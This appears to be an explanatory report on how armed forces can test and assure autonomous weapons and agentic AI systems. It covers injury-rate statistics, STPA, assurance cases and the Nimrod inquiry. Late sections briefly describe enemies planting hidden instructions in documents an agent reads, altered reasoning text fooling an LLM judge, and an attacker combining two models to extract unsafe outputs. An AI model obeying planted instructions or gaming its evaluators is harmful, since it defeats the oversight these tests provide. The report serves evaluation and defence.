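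The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose crewed vehicles on these missions suffer 10 serious injuries per 10,000 operator-hours, remotely controlled drones 2 and autonomous drones 3. The injury rate for autonomous drones is 70% lower than for crewed vehicles but 50% higher than for remotely controlled drones. Remote control is usually the fairer baseline for judging autonomy, because it already takes the crew out of the vehicle. But if jamming makes remote control impossible, the crewed vehicle is the fairer baseline. The Department of Defense recommends human performance as a benchmark for autonomous systems, but warns that relevant standards may not exist.

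The comparison also depends on whether injuries are counted per mission or per person. Suppose a mission takes four people with a remotely controlled drone and two with an autonomous one, and each drone causes one serious injury per 1,000 missions. The injury rate per mission is the same, but the risk to each person is twice as high with the autonomous drone. An army should report both rates and choose before the test which one will decide the result.

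Finally, someone has to set the largest acceptable increase in risk, called the non-inferiority margin. In this example it is one serious injury per 10,000 operator-hours, the difference between the baseline of 2 and the limit of 3.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A conventional significance test measures how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if two weapons were equally safe. Suppose crews using the new drone suffer five serious injuries in 10,000 hours. A weapon with the baseline rate of two per 10,000 hours would produce five or more about 5.3% of the time, so the increase just misses the usual 5% threshold. An official could report "no significant difference" even though the observed rate was two and a half times the baseline. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 11.7 injuries per 10,000 hours, so the true rate could be almost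 six times the baseline.

The less data there is, the easier it is to find no difference. If the drone were ten times as dangerous as the baseline, 100 hours of use would still produce no serious injuries 82% of the time. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that a non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers made the mistake of claiming equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

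A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the weapon's injury rate is at or above the limit, and the weapon passes only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. Testers calculate an upper confidence bound on the injury rate and check that it is below the limit of 3. The five injuries in 10,000 hours would fail this test, and so would 100 hours without an injury, because too little data now counts against the weapon.

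The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same reasoning to drug side effects. It also warns that a badly run trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are. An army would have this problem if units recorded only half the injuries involving the new drone, because a true rate of 4 would then look like 2.

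### How many hours the test needs

If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a trial follows a Poisson distribution, whose average is the rate multiplied by the hours. Testers need a trial length and a pass mark that satisfy two conditions:

- A drone at the limit of 3 per 10,000 hours has at most a 5% chance of passing. This is the one-sided 5% test.
- A drone at the baseline of 2 has about an 80% chance of passing. This is the test's power.

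If testers treat the baseline rate as known, about 155,000 operator-hours are enough. They would expect 31 serious injuries at the baseline rate and 46.5 at the highest acceptable rate, and the drone would pass with 35 or fewer. If 40 people were injured, the observed rate would be 2.6 per 10,000 operator-hours and the upper confidence limit 3.4. That result would show neither that the drone was acceptably safe nor that it was more dangerous than the baseline.

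The number of hours falls quickly as the margin widens:

| Largest acceptable rate per 10,000 hours | Operator-hours needed | Injuries expected at the baseline rate | Most injuries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 560,000 | 112 | 120 |
| 3 | 155,000 | 31 | 35 |
| 4 | 45,600 | 9 | 11 |
| 6 | 15,300 | 3 | 4 |

A hundred two-person crews working four hours a day would need more than six months to reach 155,000 operator-hours, and no software update would be allowed to change the drone's behaviour during that time. Large, established fleets do accumulate that much use. The US Air Force's Reaper drones flew 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, according to Air Force Times (2018). But a new weapon would not have such a record when officials were deciding whether to field it.

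The test could take longer than 155,000 hours. A one-sided 2.5% test, the European Medicines Agency's usual standard, would take about 200,000. If the army didn't know the baseline and had to measure it in the same trial, it would need about 375,000 hours with each type of drone. If every accident injured two people, the injuries would not be independent, and the 155,000 hours would double to 310,000.

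A drone that makes its operators safer is easier to approve. If its true rate were 1 per 10,000 hours, half the baseline, it would need about 30,500 hours to have the same chance of passing against the limit of 3 per 10,000.

### The nearest published comparisons

There appears to be no published study that compares injuries among people using an autonomous weapon with injuries among people using a crewed or remotely controlled one on the same missions. The closest comparison concerns trucks. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) reports how many soldiers the Army would put at risk with three kinds of automated convoy:

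- With a soldier in the driver's seat of every following truck to monitor the automation, 28% fewer soldiers would be at risk than in current convoys.
- With soldiers only in the lead truck, 37% fewer would be at risk.
- With no soldiers in any truck, 78% fewer would be at risk, but the technology for this did not exist.

These figures count the soldiers exposed to danger, but injuries also depend on how dangerous each journey is. If 37% fewer soldiers travelled but each faced 59% more risk, the expected number of casualties would be the same as before. The risk could rise this much because a convoy becomes vulnerable if one automated truck stops at an obstacle it cannot handle. RAND therefore recommended starting with a soldier in every truck, the option that removes the fewest people from danger.

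A study of armoured trucks provides a better example of how to use casualty records. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) examined whether replacing light trucks with better protected ones had saved lives. According to Breaking Defense (2012), their data included monthly casualties and vehicle use for about a fifth of US Army battalions in Iraq between May 2004 and March 2010. They found that moderately protected trucks reduced deaths in some kinds of unit, but that replacing these trucks with the heaviest type did not appreciably reduce deaths further. They attributed the fall in deaths in units with the heaviest trucks to less intense fighting.

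A critic, Gayl, disputed Rohlfs and Sullivan's data and choice of control variables and proposed counting deaths per insurgent attack instead. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* that this measure doesn't account for how the trucks affect when, where and how attacks happen. If a unit suffers 100 attacks and 10 deaths with lighter trucks, then 200 attacks and 10 deaths after switching to heavier trucks that have to stay on main roads, its deaths per attack have halved but the same number of soldiers have died. Rohlfs and Sullivan therefore counted each unit's total casualties, and an army could do the same for units that receive autonomous weapons.

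Crash rates are easier to find but are weaker evidence of operators' safety. Air Force Times reports that in fiscal 2021, the US Air Force's rate of the most serious aviation accidents was 0.94 per 100,000 flying hours for crewed aircraft and 1.96 for uncrewed aircraft. That category includes accidents that only cause costly damage, and a drone can crash without hurting anyone. The two kinds of aircraft also fly different missions.

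### What can spoil the comparison

Commanders may give a new weapon easier missions, which can make it look safer than it is. Suppose remotely controlled drones cause 5 serious injuries per 10,000 hours on dangerous missions and 1 on quiet ones. If a quarter of their hours are on dangerous missions, their overall rate is 2. Suppose the autonomous drone's rates are 50% higher, at 7.5 and 1.5. If commanders use it on dangerous missions only 5% of the time, its overall rate is 1.8, and it appears safer than the remotely controlled drones.

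Testers can reduce this problem by comparing similar missions, but they may not know everything that made a commander consider a mission dangerous. It would be better to choose the weapon for each mission at random. Commanders would not agree to that for every mission, but they could list the missions that either weapon could do and let the weapon be chosen at random for those.

The army should then count each injury against the weapon it assigned, even if the crew had taken over by remote control before the injury. Otherwise, crews who switched off the autonomy whenever they sensed danger would make it look safer than it was. But if crews kept the autonomy off 90% of the time, both groups would be doing nearly the same thing and would probably have similar injury rates, even if the autonomy were less safe. So the army should also report how many hours the crews left the autonomy on.

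With nobody aboard, commanders may also take risks they would otherwise refuse, such as sending the drone into heavier fighting and moving its launch crew closer to the front. Whether the resulting injuries should count against the drone depends on who is using the evidence. An engineer checking whether the drone is badly designed would compare crews at the same distance from the enemy, while a soldier about to join a drone unit needs to know the total risk, including the effect of the commander's decisions.

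The drone may shift some danger from its operators to other people. Suppose it reduces serious injuries among operators from 2 to 1 per 10,000 hours but raises them among nearby infantry from 0 to 3. It would pass a test of operator safety even though total injuries among these soldiers had doubled. Maintainers may also be at greater risk if the drone needs frequent repairs near the front. The army should count injuries separately for each group and set a limit for each. It should also count civilian injuries separately, so that it cannot offset harm to civilians against greater safety for its soldiers.

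Experience can bias the comparison in either direction. Air Force Times found that three types of US Air Force drone had high accident rates when they were introduced, and that the rates fell sharply as operators gained practice. A new weapon may therefore look worse in its first months than it will later. But it may look better if the first crews are handpicked and the manufacturer's engineers are on site.

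### Tracing one hazard with STPA

When deaths are too rare to count, an army can still look for ways they might happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. People and software give commands to a system, and a command that is wrong for the situation can lead to an accident even if every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method's four steps for engineers, and the Department of Defense recommends the method for autonomous systems.

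1. **Define the losses and hazards.** For the tank-hunting drone, one loss is the death of someone in the launch crew. One hazard that could cause it is the drone coming near the crew with its warhead armed.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The crew can order the drone to return. The drone's software steers it and can disarm the warhead. The crew's screen shows the drone's status.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** The analysts take each command, here the one to disarm the warhead, and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.
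4. **Work out why each might happen.**

The third step might produce this table:

| How the command could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The drone returns with its warhead armed |
| Giving it creates the danger | The drone disarms while attacking a vehicle that is about to fire on the crew |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone disarms only after it has reached the crew |
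| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The drone rearms while it is still near the crew |

For the fourth step, suppose the software disarms the warhead on the way back, when the drone is 500 metres from the launch point. The crew moved a kilometre after launch to avoid enemy fire, and the drone passes over their new position while still armed. Their screen shows "returning", so they assume the warhead is safe. Nothing has broken, and a test in which the crew stayed where they were would not have revealed the danger. Engineers could remove it by making the software disarm the warhead as soon as the drone turns back and show the warhead's state on the screen. Testers could check the change by moving a dummy crew after launch.

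*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a similar mismatch in an uncrewed jet landing on an aircraft carrier. While the jet is still high up, its software estimates that the crosswind is too strong and abandons the landing, although the jet has too little fuel to try again. The remote operator has heard that the wind at the landing site is fine and expects the jet to land, so the operator doesn't order it to land until too late.

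Bowers works in a US Air Force test squadron that used the method on the XQ-58A, a large drone, before neural networks first flew it in July 2023. The drone had already been through the required safety reviews. According to the Department of Defense, the analysts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures.

The drone's flight computer kept each command from the neural networks within a safe range but did not check for unsafe combinations, or for a series of commands that could make the aircraft swing more and more widely. Another mechanism switched the AI off if the drone exceeded set speeds or altitudes, but testers could not easily change those settings, so they could not test the mechanism without flying to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct sign of what the AI was doing, and the "autonomy mode" indicator did not always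 mean that the AI was in control.

By then the design was fixed, so the team had to deal with some of these problems through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a drone's injury rate is below 3 per 10,000 hours, and its results depend heavily on who does the analysis. An army would need to repeat the analysis for each way the drone could harm its operators, including by failing when they depend on it.

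### Evidence when injuries are too rare to count

Testers could shorten the test by counting near misses. Suppose crews record every occasion on which an armed drone comes within 100 metres of a friendly soldier, and there are 50 for each serious injury. The baseline is then 100 near misses per 10,000 hours and the limit is 150, so testers need about 3,100 hours instead of 155,000. But this works only if a near miss is equally likely to end in injury with either weapon. If a remote pilot often turns away at the last moment and the autonomous drone does not, the autonomous drone could cause twice as many injuries with the same number of near misses. Crews also have to report near misses honestly, or sensors have to record them.

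Testers can also compare the two weapons in a simulator. In a paired trial, each crew faces the same kind of danger with both weapons, in random order and with changed details so that they cannot simply remember what happened. Suppose 200 crews take part and testers count how many lose a simulated crew member:

- 15 crews lose someone with both weapons.
- 6 lose someone only with the autonomous drone.
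- 5 lose someone only with the remotely controlled drone.
- 174 lose nobody.

The loss rate is 10.5% with the autonomous drone and 10% with the other. The 95% upper limit on the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, so the autonomous drone passes if the margin is five points. With the same rates from separate groups of 200 crews, the upper limit would have been 5.5 points and the drone would have failed. Pairing lowers the limit because testers can set aside the losses of the 15 crews who lost someone both times, which were probably due to the scenario or the crews' own skill. The result holds outside the simulator only if real crews and drones behave as they did in it.

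An army can then field the weapon in stages and treat each stage as a safety study. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) compares this to licensing drivers. Its example is a reconnaissance drone that has trouble with wind and tall obstacles. The drone would first get a licence for light winds over flat terrain, then separate licences for stronger winds and for terrain with obstacles, and finally one for general use. For the tank-hunting drone, the first licence might cover open country with no friendly troops beyond the launch crew. A good record there would not justify using it among advancing infantry, because it would have had little chance to attack friendly troops.

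The army needs to write down a stopping rule before each stage. It could end the stage immediately if the drone attacked its own side, or if five serious injuries from any cause occurred within 10,000 operator-hours. A drone with the baseline rate would reach five injuries about 5% of the time, and a drone three times as dangerous about 71% of the time. A drone exactly at the limit of 3 would do so only 18% of the time. The rule therefore protects crews from a very dangerous weapon, but completing a stage does not show that the weapon is acceptably safe.

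The margin can also become stricter from one stage to the next. The US Food and Drug Administration did this for diabetes drugs in 2008. Before approval, a company had to rule out an 80% increase in the risk of serious heart problems. If its data did not also rule out a 30% increase, it had to run another trial after approval. The FDA later proposed a different approach, after advisers said that these requirements should depend on signs of risk seen during development instead of being the same for every drug. An army could rule out a rate of 6 per 10,000 hours during limited fielding, which takes about 15,300 hours, and a rate of 3 per 10,000 hours before general use. The army should tell the first crews that they have a weaker guarantee until the stricter limit is met.

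### Who should set the margin

The margin depends on how much additional risk is acceptable. Statisticians cannot work that out from the data, but they can explain what a proposed margin means. Setting the limit at 3 serious injuries per 10,000 operator-hours instead of 2 allows up to 100 more injuries over a million hours. A drone can then pass even when it is clearly more dangerous than the baseline. If a million hours produced 240 injuries, the increase over the expected 200 would be statistically significant, but the drone would still pass because the upper confidence limit would be about 2.7, which is below 3.

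Developers benefit from a wide margin, and a test team may be tempted to choose one that fits its budget. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important difference, the European Medicines Agency wants drug companies to admit it instead of adopting "an arbitrary achievable margin". It also does not let them justify a wider margin with benefits they only expect. By the same reasoning, an army should not relax the safety limit because it hopes the drone will destroy more tanks. It can weigh safety against effectiveness once it has measured both.

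Drug researchers often ask patients what difference would matter to them. The soldiers who will work with the weapon should be consulted in a similar way, since they would bear the additional risk and usually cannot refuse it. They should not decide alone, because a limit that keeps a useful weapon out of service may endanger other soldiers. A senior official who is accountable for both casualties and the mission should make the final decision, and should publish the figure and the reasons for it within the armed forces before the trial starts. In the United States, a margin for operator safety could be one of the minimum thresholds that the under secretary for research and engineering already has to oversee.

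Some soldiers might reasonably want a margin of zero. A drone exactly as safe as the baseline would almost never pass such a test, however long it lasted, so the drone would have to be safer than the baseline. If it halved the injury rate, a test of about 91,000 operator-hours would have roughly an 80% chance of showing an improvement. A zero margin would be a fair demand when the army's main argument for autonomy is that it protects soldiers.

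Officials also have to decide which baseline to use for the next weapon. If each new model is allowed to be 50% more dangerous than the last, the limit rises from 3 to 4.5 and then to 6.75 per 10,000 hours. The third model could then injure more than three times as many people as the original. Axelsson describes the same gradual decline in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep". An army can prevent it by keeping the original baseline of 2, or by lowering the baseline whenever a safer weapon enters service.

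## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence to a decision

Officials deciding whether to field a weapon rarely have a single result that settles the matter. They may have a proof about its firing software, a few hundred live trials, a simulator study and an experiment on supervisors, each covering a different part of the question. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. When it deals only with safety, engineers call it a safety case. Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

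### Claims, evidence and argument

A claim is a statement of what must be true for the weapon to be acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed or proved about the weapon. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence from particular tests in particular conditions supports the claim about the weapon in service.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that officials need claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. Officials have no basis for confidence in a claim without evidence, and testers who collect data without a claim don't know what question the data should answer. The argument is easy to leave out. A test report might state that a gun passed 300 trials and conclude that it is safe, without explaining why trials on a dry range in June are evidence of how it will perform in a muddy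 camp in January.

### A small case for a sentry gun

An autonomous sentry gun stands at the edge of a camp and fires at whatever it classifies as an attacker. Its crew live and work in a marked safe area behind it. The top claim is that while the gun guards a fixed camp, it will not fire on its own crew. Three sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A disarmed gun cannot fire | The arming switch physically breaks the firing circuit. Testers tried to fire the gun 3,000 times with the switch off, and it never fired. |
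| Whenever the gun is armed, the whole crew is in the safe area | Opening the gate of the safe area disarms the gun. Observers checked 300 armings during exercises and never found anyone outside. |
| An armed gun cannot fire into the safe area | Engineers proved that the modelled software never fires with the barrel pointing there. Steel end-stops held in all 300 attempts to force the barrel past them. |

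The argument is that the gun is always either disarmed or armed. If it is disarmed, it cannot fire. If it is armed, the crew are all in the safe area, and it cannot fire into that area. So if the three sub-claims are true, the top claim must be true. The case does not require showing that the gun can recognise its crew, which would be much harder.

The evidence leaves some doubt about the sub-claims. After 300 clean checks, for example, someone could still be outside in up to 1% of armings. If reviewers are 95% sure of each sub-claim, they may be only 85% sure that all three are true. Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole case, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice.

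The argument would fail if the gun's mount turned, because the software limit and the end-stops both work relative to it. In every trial the testers had bolted the mount to concrete, but at a real camp it may stand on soil, and recoil could slowly turn it. A turn of 10 degrees moves the edge of the protected area by almost 9 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Both protections would then fail together, and the gun could fire on a crew member who was standing where they were supposed to be.

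Engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. Hawkins separates rebutting challenges, which offer evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which attack the link between the evidence and the claim. A record of the gun firing into the safe area would be a rebuttal. The loose mount is an undercutting challenge, because every test result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim. The designers could add a sensor that disarms the gun if the mount turns by more than one degree, and then test the gun on soil, since more trials on concrete would not help.

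The top claim is also narrow, so the army needs a separate case that the gun will stop attackers, and another covering friendly troops who may be outside the safe area.

### Licences for particular tasks

In 2016, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, proposed step-by-step licences that are also based on assurance cases. Each licence, issued by a military authority, would specify the system's missions, its surroundings and how it would be operated. Like a driving licence, it would show that the authority has enough assurance for that purpose, not prove that the system will never fail.

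Each licence would rest on several assurance cases, for example on safety, security and effectiveness. The authority could also license each mode of control separately. It might first license the sentry gun to fire under close human control, and later to fire by itself at drones. A narrow licence would justify limited fielding if the weapon was already useful within the licence's limits, and data from service would then count as evidence for a wider licence.

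To judge what a system does, testers need a standard of good behaviour, a method of comparing the system's behaviour with that standard, and a way to express the result. Tate and colleagues liken these to an answer key, a grader and a score. The standard does not have to specify the best action in advance. For example, choosing a path across rough ground is difficult, but anyone can see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck.

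Engineers can build some of these checks into the system, but this changes the system, so it needs testing again. On the Boeing 787, developers built a check for misaligned packets of transponder data into the software that handled such errors. They set no standard for how well the new software should work and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

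Systems that learn would need periodic retesting, or retesting whenever monitoring showed their decisions drifting from the standard. The authority could then narrow the licence, reset the system to its original state or recall it.

The comparison with drivers has limits. Testers cannot generalise from one short trial as an examiner does from one drive. A software fault is also present in every copy of the weapon, while a driver's bad habit affects one car. Tate and colleagues found few practical methods for combining evidence about separate modules to license the whole system.

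### The 2025 framework for the US military

Researchers from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory have since turned the idea of claims into a general process. In the version that Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the top claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. The process has three phases:

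1. Developers prepare by describing the system and its scope, breaking the top claim into smaller ones, and agreeing what evidence each needs and how people will review it.
2. They establish assurance by testing, fixing problems and testing again until the reviewers accept the case.
3. They maintain assurance by monitoring the system in service. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk.

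One advantage is that a single case combines evidence from offices that usually work separately. Security testers might search the sentry gun's software for known weaknesses while a safety board checks its motors. Both could pass the gun without checking whether an enemy could make it swing dangerously by holding up a printed pattern that confuses the camera. Kapusta and colleagues also hope that clear requirements and less repeated testing will get systems into service faster.

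However, the framework sets no acceptable level of risk and leaves methods and responsibilities to each programme. Its definition of "assured" is also weak, because it requires only that the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Under that definition, a persuasive case built on poor evidence could make a weapon assured. Reviewers would do better to use the paper's definition of assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence.

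### The Nimrod and the case that gave the expected answer

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them argue for the answer they want. People who have spent years building a weapon, and whose employer needs it approved, tend to notice evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it is not. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

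The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot-air pipe at about 400 degrees. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the danger was missed in the aircraft's safety case.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had worked on the case from 2001 to 2005. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was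 in both groups, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without having read the reports.

Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But much of that record was evidence about an earlier design in less demanding use. Engineers had added a permanent system for refuelling in flight in about 1989, the fleet was ageing, and the air force had been flying it harder since the late 1990s. A hot-air duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

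Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that the operators and engineers at the Nimrod's base knew the aircraft best, but none of them took part in its safety case and few even knew it existed. He complains that military safety cases in general tended to support the conclusion the customer or designer wanted.

Besides bias, the review blamed careless work, budget cuts and the ministry's decision to put a fairly junior person in charge. The fatal hazard was already on the list, so a better search for hazards would not have been enough without someone who read the list and refused to sign. The 2006 request to release the Patriot's new software similarly passed over known problems.

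Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to them, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

### Challenge, recorded doubts and expiry dates

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", having the armed services rather than contractors write them, and giving operators and maintainers a major part in the work. A soldier who had set up guns on wet ground might have thought of the loose mount long before an engineer did.

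Hawkins wants developers to look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument. In his example, engineers start a case for an insulin pump with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When they challenge the list, they find from earlier pumps that patients can be allergic to the materials, so they add allergy as a fourth. Developers can answer a challenge by showing that it is wrong, changing the design or the argument, giving reasons to trust a disputed document, setting rules for users, or monitoring the pump in service.

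Authors who challenge their own case may still share the same blind spots, so Hawkins adds an independent review. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes that outside reviewers are a good defence against bias but usually take part only occasionally, and mostly late in the work. It suggests writing a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. For the sentry gun, a separate team would argue as strongly as it could that the gun will shoot its crew. Trying to win that argument would give the team a reason to ask what the mount stands on.

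Doubts are useful later only if someone writes them down. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, found 16 things that records of doubts ought to include, and designed a standard card for them. One of their own examples is a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A simplified card for the sentry gun might look like this:

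| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The mount may turn, so that the limits no longer protect the crew |
| Source | An artillery sergeant, during a review of the second prototype |
| Reasoning | Every trial used a concrete base |
| Where it applies | Guns on soil, sand or snow |
| Response | A sensor disarms the gun if the mount turns by more than 1 degree |
| Remaining risk | An undetected shift of up to 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres, or a failed sensor |
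| Look again if | The army changes the mount, a sensor fails or a crew reports movement |

The team should also keep cards for rejected doubts, because the reasons for rejecting them may stop being true. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users, so it is unknown whether they make systems safer. A team could also write many cards about trivial doubts and miss an important one.

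The last remedy is to give evidence an expiry date. Richard and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which remaining uncertainty is no longer acceptable and naming someone responsible for it. The proof about the sentry gun's software could expire with any update, the end-stop tests after a set number of rounds, and the crew observations after a year or a change in training. Such a rule would have required someone at the Ministry of Defence to ask whether the Nimrod's early record still counted as evidence after the refuelling system was installed.

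Abeywickrama and colleagues propose software that links each claim to its evidence and to monitors on the working system. When a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the claim reopens. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety. So far they have built only the part used during design.

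### Eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken

The sentry gun's assurance case works because the gun can do only a few things. An agentic system, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. If an officer asks one to find enough fuel trucks for tomorrow's advance, it might search several databases, message units, hand part of the job to another agent and save the answers for later use. Such systems usually run on large language models, which the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing does not cover.

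In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a group of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. To find out what such testing could show, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, all of which agentic systems weaken. The examples below are based on their scenarios.

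1. **Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one.** A system proposes moving a repair unit between two rear areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit transfers", but testing the harmless one reveals nothing about the dangerous one.
2. **Testers know what information the system will receive.** A system that tracks ships decides for itself which radars and sonars to consult. If it consults different ones in fog, testers cannot easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sensors changed the result. It may also read a document in which an enemy has hidden instructions.
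3. **The system's connections stay fixed.** An ally joins an operation and links its own agents to the coalition's network. They follow different rules of engagement, and the earlier tests did not include them.
4. **Repeated trials show how a stable system behaves.** Two headquarters give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans, although neither made a mistake. Each step depends on the one before, so small differences grow.
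5. **Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system.** A system on a warship passes its picture of nearby vessels from one watch to the next, mixing sightings with its own guesses. The stored guesses affect what it does later, but the software is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.
6. **The goal stays the same.** A system moves air defences from one brigade to another. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander, and the order looks the same either way.
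7. **Tests of the parts say something about the whole.** Three agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but they assume different start times, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them.
8. **A person can supervise the system.** An agent proposes moving units most often when the battle is busiest, which is when officers have least time to check. They begin to approve everything.

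Richard and colleagues conclude that the argument is the weak part of an assurance case for such a system. Testers can work honestly and report accurate results that still give little reason to expect the same behaviour in service, as with the gun on concrete.

### Ten narrower claims

A broad claim that an agentic system is safe and effective has too little support. Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods improve.

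Three concern what the system may do: commanders trust it only for a stated role in stated conditions, evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks good, and software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they happen. The software check resembles runtime assurance. Recognising unsafe plans is difficult, partly because evaluators often use another language model as the judge. In one study the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

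Another three claims concern change over time: that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, that they can trace its cause and judge whether it was justified, and that corrections reach every part of the system in time. To measure ordinary variation, testers have to run the same task many times. Say a planning agent normally chooses the northern route in 80% of runs. If it chose that route in only 6 of 10 new runs, this could easily be chance, since a result that low would occur about 12% of the time even if nothing had changed. If it chose that route in 60 of 100 runs, testers could be confident that its behaviour had changed.

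An error is hard to correct once other agents have copied it. If an agent wrongly labels a fishing boat as hostile and three other agents copy the label into their summaries, correcting the original leaves three wrong copies. Methods exist for tracing these copies, but the system may act on a wrong label before the correction arrives.

The remaining four claims apply to groups of agents: testers re-establish for the whole group the confidence they had in its members, they can observe and test the messages agents exchange, they can trace failures to their source and measure how errors spread, and they can detect behaviour that appears only in the group. The paper cites an experiment in which an attacker who combined two AI models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment shows that components that are safe alone can be unsafe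 together, but the 43% figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

Richard and colleagues reasoned from descriptions of agents and test methods without testing any agents. They also saw only public documents, and secret programmes may have better methods. Their eight assumptions are best used by anyone reviewing a case to ask whether each one holds for that system.

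They did not assess whether humans can supervise such systems, which they call the largest gap. Doing so would require experiments on people, which their collection of test practices did not cover, and a stable measure of the system's performance to judge how much people should rely on it. Armed forces promise human oversight of agentic systems, but without criteria for adequate supervision, that promise means only that an operator is present.

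### How evidence ages

Updates are the most obvious reason that evidence goes out of date. An update to an agentic system can be easy to overlook, because engineers may reword the language model's standing instructions or connect it to another database without changing the model itself. Either change can alter what the system does.

Stored memory can change how a system behaves without any update. An agent that has spent a month with one brigade may have learned that a certain radar often gives false alarms, and may then ignore a real one. Wiping the memory would restore the system that testers examined, but the memory is one reason the brigade finds the system useful. Richard and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers keep a frozen copy of the system as officials approved it, feed the copy a sample of the messages that the working system receives, and treat a growing difference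 between the two as a reason to test again.

The enemy can make evidence obsolete even if the weapon and its memory stay the same. For example, 3,000 clean trials might show that a tank-hunting drone attacks a friendly vehicle in fewer than 0.1% of missions. The enemy might then learn to jam the signal that identifies friendly vehicles. If it jams the signal in 5% of missions, and the drone attacks a friendly vehicle in a fifth of those, the rate rises to at least 1%, ten times the limit. Comparing the drone with a frozen copy would not reveal the problem, because the jamming would mislead both equally. The army would need reports from the field and fresh trials against the enemy's current methods.

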